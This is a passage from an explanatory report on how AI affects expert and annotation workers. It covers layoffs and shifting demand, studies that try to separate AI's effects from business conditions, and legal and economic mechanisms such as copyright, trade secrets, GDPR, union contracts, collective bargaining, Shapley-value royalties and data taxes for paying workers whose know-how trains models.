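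The results show that many firms now spend less on freelancers and more on AI, and that the firms that had relied on freelancers most increased their AI spending most. But the $0.03 also doesn't mean that three cents of AI can do a dollar's worth of a freelancer's work. A firm might have hired an employee instead, used AI from Google or Microsoft, which the data leaves out, or stopped needing the work. The data also leaves out the cost of engineers and other staff who make the AI useful.

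### Annotators

People who label data and grade answers can lose work more directly, when a developer no longer needs the kind of data they make. In September 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, dismissed at least 500 of its roughly 1,500 annotators. According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), the company's email said "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions." The notice came on a Friday evening, and Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reports that xAI told the dismissed workers it would pay their salaries until 30 November.

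A day later, xAI said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. In March 2026 it was recruiting bankers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). By early June, less than nine months after promising to expand, it had paused hiring of specialists too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026).

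xAI had paused hiring, but its data team still included hundreds of experts when an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink took it over a few days later (Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team*, 2026). The shift from generalists to specialists fits Esposito and Zhang's theory that easier questions lose their value first as models improve. But a change of strategy or a need to save money could have led to the same events.

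Workers can also move from one kind of annotation to another. A few days after Mercor cancelled Katya's first project, it offered her work grading chatbot conversations, 科技迷M reports. Many of the users appeared to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The offer came on a Sunday evening, and the introductory call would start 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted because her previous job had ended so suddenly, and she worked until she had to sleep.

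These cases are too few to show how long a type of annotation work typically lasts. A data company could use its own records to measure the time between the first and last orders for each type of task, and to check whether the people who did those tasks then got other work.

### Separating the causes

Demand for a group of workers may fall because AI learned to do their work from their own output, because it learned from other people or by practising against a verifier, or because employers had less money to spend. Most of the studies above can't separate these causes. A measure of exposure shows what a model can do, but not whose work it learned from.

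Better data on who uses AI would help separate its effects from those of ordinary business conditions. Researchers could link American payroll records to each firm's AI use, as Humlum and Vestergaard did with Danish records, and also to AI use by the firm's customers. They could then detect the losses at the two advertising agencies, whose clients had started writing their own advertisements.

Researchers would need to vary the training data to find out what workers lose when a model learns from their own records. The customer-support study couldn't do this, because every agent with an assistant used one trained on their own company's chats. Suppose a company instead randomly divided 90 contact centres into three equal groups and followed their best agents' pay for two years. The results below are invented.

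| Contact centres | Change in the best agents' pay |
|---|---|
| No assistant | +4% |
| Assistant trained only on other companies' chats | +1% |
| Assistant also trained on the centre's own best agents | −3% |

Business conditions would account for the 4% rise in the centres without an assistant. An assistant that wasn't trained on these agents' chats would have lowered their pay growth by 3 percentage points, and training on their chats would have lowered it by another 4. The company would have to assign whole centres rather than individual agents, because a higher bonus target affects everyone in a centre. The researchers would also have to follow agents who left, since those whose pay was hurt most might leave first.

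An experiment like this can measure the effect of one company's records, but not the effect of everything a profession has published. The leading models have all trained on much the same public text, so researchers have no comparison group of writers or programmers whose published work is missing from all of them.

Translation might offer a rough substitute, because some language pairs have far more published translations than others. Researchers could follow the same clients' orders across many pairs, so that a cut in a client's budget would affect all of them. If demand fell further in the pairs with many published translations, and had not already been falling faster there, the difference would estimate what translators lost because models had learned from their past work. But translators may lose work even in pairs with few published translations, because models can transfer what they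 learn from one language to another.

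## Who owns know-how, and how could workers be paid for it?

A translator would usually have no legal right to compensation when a model learned from her past work, even if she could prove what she lost. The law protects particular texts, inventions and secrets, and often gives the rights to whoever paid for the work. Nobody owns the underlying skill, so she can use it in her next job, but a developer can also teach it to a model.

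### Contracts and copyright

In the United States, the Copyright Act makes an employer the legal author of what its staff write as part of their jobs, unless both sides sign an agreement that says otherwise. The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 makes the employer the first owner of such work. In Germany, the person who wrote the work remains its author, but the employer normally gets the right to use it, and for software the law gives the employer all the economic rights by default.

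Contractors start from a stronger position. An American contractor owns what she writes unless it falls into one of nine categories and she agrees in writing that it is "made for hire". The categories include tests and answer material for tests, which may or may not cover a rubric. Buyers usually avoid the question by having her sign over all her rights. The Copyright Act lets authors cancel such a transfer after 35 years, but a rubric written in 2026 will be worth very little by then.

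A lawyer who kept the copyright in her memo could object to someone copying its wording, but not to a model that approaches contracts the way she does, because US copyright doesn't extend to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation". She might also have a claim over the copies a developer makes during training, but American courts are still working out when that copying is fair use, meaning copying the law allows without permission.

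A dispute over expert writing led to the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters sells Westlaw, a legal research service whose headnotes summarise points from court rulings. Its attorney-editors wrote the headnotes, as Ritti and Whitford (2026) report in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*. Ross Intelligence, a startup, trained a competing search tool on about 25,000 memos from a contractor, LegalEase, whose lawyers had used the headnotes to write them. On 29 September 2026 a US appeals court ruled against Ross and in favour of Thomson Reuters, which owned the headnotes its attorney-editors had written.

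The ruling may not reach chatbots. Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026), published before the hearing, noted that Ross's tool didn't generate text, that the headnotes took relatively little creativity, and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a novelist. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), from a rights holders' group, reads the ruling more broadly. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are only a few ways to state an idea. If short legal summaries qualify for copyright, the criteria in a rubric might too. The data company or its customer would usually own those criteria, so stronger copyright could help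 the buyers of expert data more than the experts.

### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law also mostly protects companies. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act covers information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The claims handler's list of dishonest garages might qualify, but the insurer would normally own it, so the insurer could sue her for taking it to a competitor, and she would have no claim if the insurer trained a model on it.

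The EU's Trade Secrets Directive doesn't restrict employees' use of experience and skills they honestly acquired in the normal course of their work. This protects their freedom to change jobs, but it doesn't let them stop a former employer from using a copy of what they know. Self-employed experts can own trade secrets, such as a private method of valuing companies, but they can lose that protection if they reveal the method to a buyer without a confidentiality agreement.

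### What European law adds for recorded employees

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers recordings that could identify a worker. An employer needs a legal basis for making them and must tell the worker what they are for. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines that employees can rarely give free consent because they may fear the consequences of refusing. Employers therefore often rely on a legitimate interest in the data, and the worker can object. An employer that kept messages to investigate complaints can't automatically reuse them to train a model. The Board added in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not necessarily anonymous, so some of these duties may apply to the model too.

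The GDPR protects information about a worker, but not her skill. If an employer removes everything that could identify her, the regulation no longer applies to the remaining data, and a model can still learn her method from it. The GDPR also doesn't give her a right to payment.

Contractors who make training data have also begun to use the GDPR. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) reports accusations that Scale AI spied on its AI trainers. The privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints, according to an AI-written summary in Hetzscholdt's *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (2026). The group alleges that Scale's Outlier platform tracked workers, subjected them to invasive biometric checks and failed to honour their requests to see their data.

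Germany's Works Constitution Act gives employees a collective say over technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. An employer needs the agreement of an elected works council before introducing it, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree. Software that logs clicks and keystrokes is clearly covered. But in 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to let a works council block the use of ChatGPT through employees' private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there. A council can use its veto to negotiate limits, such as a ban on training models with recordings of employees' work. It has less power to negotiate payment for those recordings, since the Act leaves pay mainly to agreements between unions and employers.

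The EU's AI Act deals more with how employers use AI on their staff than with where the training data comes from. It classes systems that evaluate workers or influence promotion and dismissal as high-risk, and employers must inform workers and their representatives before using one. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. A model trained on the claims handler's work to write routine letters would not normally count as high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, but it doesn't have to name individual contributors.

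The United States has no comparable federal privacy law. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that after Spirit Airlines collapsed in 2026, it sold employee records, Teams messages and millions of emails to Google for $10 million. The flight attendants' union objected, and Google agreed to a privacy covenant meant to anonymise the data. A federal judge approved the sale in November. If 10,000 employees had shared the price equally, each would have received $1,000. A bill in Washington State would ban the sale of workplace records even if they were de-identified.

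### Who gets paid in data deals

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected details of data deals from 2020 to 2025 using public announcements, company filings and press reports. As mentioned earlier, they counted seven major deals out of 24 that paid the original creators, but the list behind that count marks eight entries as paying creators, nine as not paying them, and seven as unclear, partial, variable or not applicable.

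One of the eight is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, worth about $3,000 a book. It ended a lawsuit over pirated copies, after a US judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use. Only a third of the listed deals clearly paid the people who made the data, though some entries, such as Salesforce's purchase of the software company Informatica, have little to do with creators. Most data deals are private, so nobody can check how typical these are.

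The paper identifies five ways of pricing data.

| Pricing mechanism | What the buyer pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit | Each book, song or minute of video | $5,000 for a HarperCollins book, split equally with the author |
| Aggregate licence | Access to a whole collection for a limited time | More than $250 million over five years from OpenAI to News Corp |
| Service | Labelling, cleaning or checking existing data | Scale AI's annotation work |
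| Commission | New data made to order | Mercor's expert data |
| Open commons | Nothing, since governments, research institutions or volunteers bear the cost | The Protein Data Bank |

Creators are most likely to be paid when the buyer pays per unit or commissions the work, because it is clear whose book or hour of labour the buyer is paying for. When a buyer licenses a whole archive, the money goes to whoever controls the archive. At the French newspaper *Le Monde*, however, journalists receive 25% of the revenue from the paper's AI licences, a share that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to union leverage.

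### Union contracts

Hollywood's unions have put terms on AI training into their contracts. The Writers Guild of America's 2026 agreement covers American screenwriters until 1 May 2030. It entitles the union to written notice if a studio sells an outside company a licence to train a commercial, public AI system on members' scripts. If the union asks, the studio must meet it to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". American actors have almost the same clause until 30 June 2030, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

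Neither clause requires consent or sets a price, and neither covers a studio that trains its own model. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* concludes that licensing scripts for training has become only "slightly more onerous". Still, 90% of voting writers backed their contract, according to the WGA, and 91% of voting actors backed theirs, according to Screen Daily.

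A defender of the clauses could reply that a union can't bargain over a licence it doesn't know about. Notices should show the writers' union, the WGA, how much money is involved before the next negotiations. In *Know Your Rights*, the WGA also reserves the right to argue that its contract or other law already prohibits training AI on writers' material.

Actors won much firmer terms for digital replicas (computer-generated versions of a particular person). A producer that uses a replica the actor already had needs her consent and must pay at least the minimum rate for a day's acting. She also gets residuals (payments for reuse) wherever a live performance would earn them. From July 2027, producers will need consent to dub a performance into another language using a replica. If a producer breaks its commitments on wholly synthetic characters, the union can seek damages beyond what a human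 actor would have earned.

The difference arises partly because an actor can recognise her own face on screen, while a screenwriter can't tell from a chatbot's dialogue whether it learned from her script. An accountant whose working papers trained a model can't tell from its output either, and in the United States she probably has no union.

### Property rights in expertise

Acemoglu and colleagues want workers to own their expertise and creative work. They compare today's AI training to the Napster era of music piracy, when technology moved faster than the law and creators lost out. They are also concerned about firms that train models on their own employees' performance. They think creators should get something when a model could compete with them, though they don't consider all AI training theft.

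Their proposal doesn't specify who would own a team's methods, how long the right would last, or whether a worker could sign it away. If the first accountant to record a way of detecting fraud owned the method, for example, she could charge every other accountant who used it. Copyright excludes methods so that other people can use and improve them.

A narrower right could cover only the use of a worker's records for training, leaving everyone free to use the skill. But employers could then require new staff to sign the right over, as buyers of expert data already do with copyright. Under Germany's Employee Inventions Act, which deals with a similar problem, an employer can claim an employee's invention but then owes her reasonable compensation, which she can't waive in advance. The Act covers inventions that could qualify for a patent or similar protection, so a legislature would have to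 extend the idea to recorded work. Even then, an individual worker's right would be worth little if a colleague's records could replace hers, as in the bargaining model described earlier.

### Bargaining as a group

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that people who produce information should negotiate through organisations they trust. Such an organisation might represent researchers or journalists and bargain over payment, permitted uses and reporting. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition between sellers pushes its price towards zero. Patents, copyright and secrecy have kept prices higher in the past. Vincent and colleagues expect AI to weaken some of these protections by making it easier to extract the unprotected ideas in a text, and want collective bargaining to compensate.

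In the United States, a group like this could break antitrust law. Employees can generally bargain together, but the law may treat independent contractors who agree on a price as competitors fixing prices. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask regulators for a "safe harbor", a rule defining which joint bargaining is legal. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines already allow some self-employed people in the EU to negotiate their pay together, including those who work alone through digital labour platforms.

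The group also has to control enough of the supply. Suppose a developer needs 100 radiologists and 5,000 are qualified. If 4,000 join a guild, the developer can still hire from the other 1,000. But if the work requires a rare specialism that only 120 people have, and 60 of them join, the developer can't find 100 without the guild. Developers can also use old records or synthetic data instead, so a guild has the most leverage when the knowledge is new and scarce.

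Vincent and colleagues don't think regulation or open models would be adequate alternatives. They expect AI companies to use their political influence against regulation, and governments to struggle to coordinate across borders. Open models may remain weaker than the best closed ones, and people still need capital to profit from them. Vincent and colleagues also argue that contributors with a stake in the result would supply better data. But higher data prices could hurt small developers more than OpenAI or Google, which would work against the paper's aim of spreading power more widely.

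### Royalties and the problem of measuring contribution

Royalties would keep paying experts for as long as a model earned money from their data. Zahn and colleagues argue that contributors deserve pay in proportion to the quality of their contributions. But paying people for their effect on a model requires a way to measure that effect.

The obvious way to measure one person's contribution is to retrain the model without their data and see how much worse it gets. Suppose two accountants separately submit nearly identical guides to detecting fraud, and a tax lawyer submits something unrelated. Either guide alone would add $100,000 to the model's earnings, but both together would add only $102,000. The lawyer's work adds $40,000 with or without the guides, so all three submissions together add $142,000.

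| Contributor | Value alone | Loss if only this contribution is removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accountant | $100,000 | $2,000 | $51,000 |
| Second accountant | $100,000 | $2,000 | $51,000 |
| Tax lawyer | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The developer loses almost nothing by removing either guide, because the other remains. If the developer paid royalties in proportion to these losses, the lawyer would get 91% of the money even though the guides account for most of the value.

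The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging what a contribution adds over every order in which the contributions could arrive. Each accountant comes before the other in half of the orders, adding $100,000, and after the other in the rest, adding $2,000, for an average of $51,000.

Calculating this exactly means training a model on every possible combination of contributions, or 2ⁿ models for n contributions. Twenty contributions need about a million models, and 50 need about 10¹⁵. Zahn and colleagues mention faster methods, including influence functions, which estimate without retraining how removing an example would change the model. But even if accountants were paid according to an accurate estimate, each would get almost nothing.

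People could also cheat by submitting the same work twice. Suppose the first accountant submits a reworded copy of her guide under another name, and the copy adds a further $2,000 in value. Each of the three similar guides now has a Shapley value of about $34,700. Her two accounts together earn about $69,300, while the other accountant's payment falls from $51,000 to about $34,700. Payments also depend on how the developer measures value. A specialist's notes on a rare disease would appear worthless if no test case involved the disease.

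The quality weights that Zahn and colleagues propose, described earlier, require less computation, but they indicate who supplied good data rather than whose data changed the model. The paper suggests combining the two kinds of measure.

Royalties don't have to be this precise. The equal split at HarperCollins gives an author $2,500 per book without anyone calculating what the model learned from it. A data company could put a fixed share of its revenue into a fund and divide it among workers by the number of their tasks it accepted. This would be easy to check, but it would pay the same for a brilliant task as for an ordinary one and encourage people to submit as many tasks as possible.

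### Taxing data

A tax could raise money from AI without measuring anyone's contribution. The simulation by Chequer and colleagues used a 0.74% tax on firms' profits and data sales to insure workers against automation. Taxing data sales alone would raise little. At 0.74%, the tax on Spirit's $10 million sale to Google would have been $74,000. A high tax on data sales would also give companies a reason to train models in-house on their own staff's records, because they wouldn't be selding any data.

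Including profits, as the simulation did, makes the tax harder to avoid. The tax can also help people who never supplied data, such as a graduate who can't find a first job. But it gives data suppliers no say in how a developer uses their data, and the money may not reach them.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a different tax reform. They say the US tax code taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for investing in software to automate work, and they want to tax the two equally. This wouldn't pay anyone for past data, but it would weaken an employer's incentive to replace the claims handler with the model she helped train.
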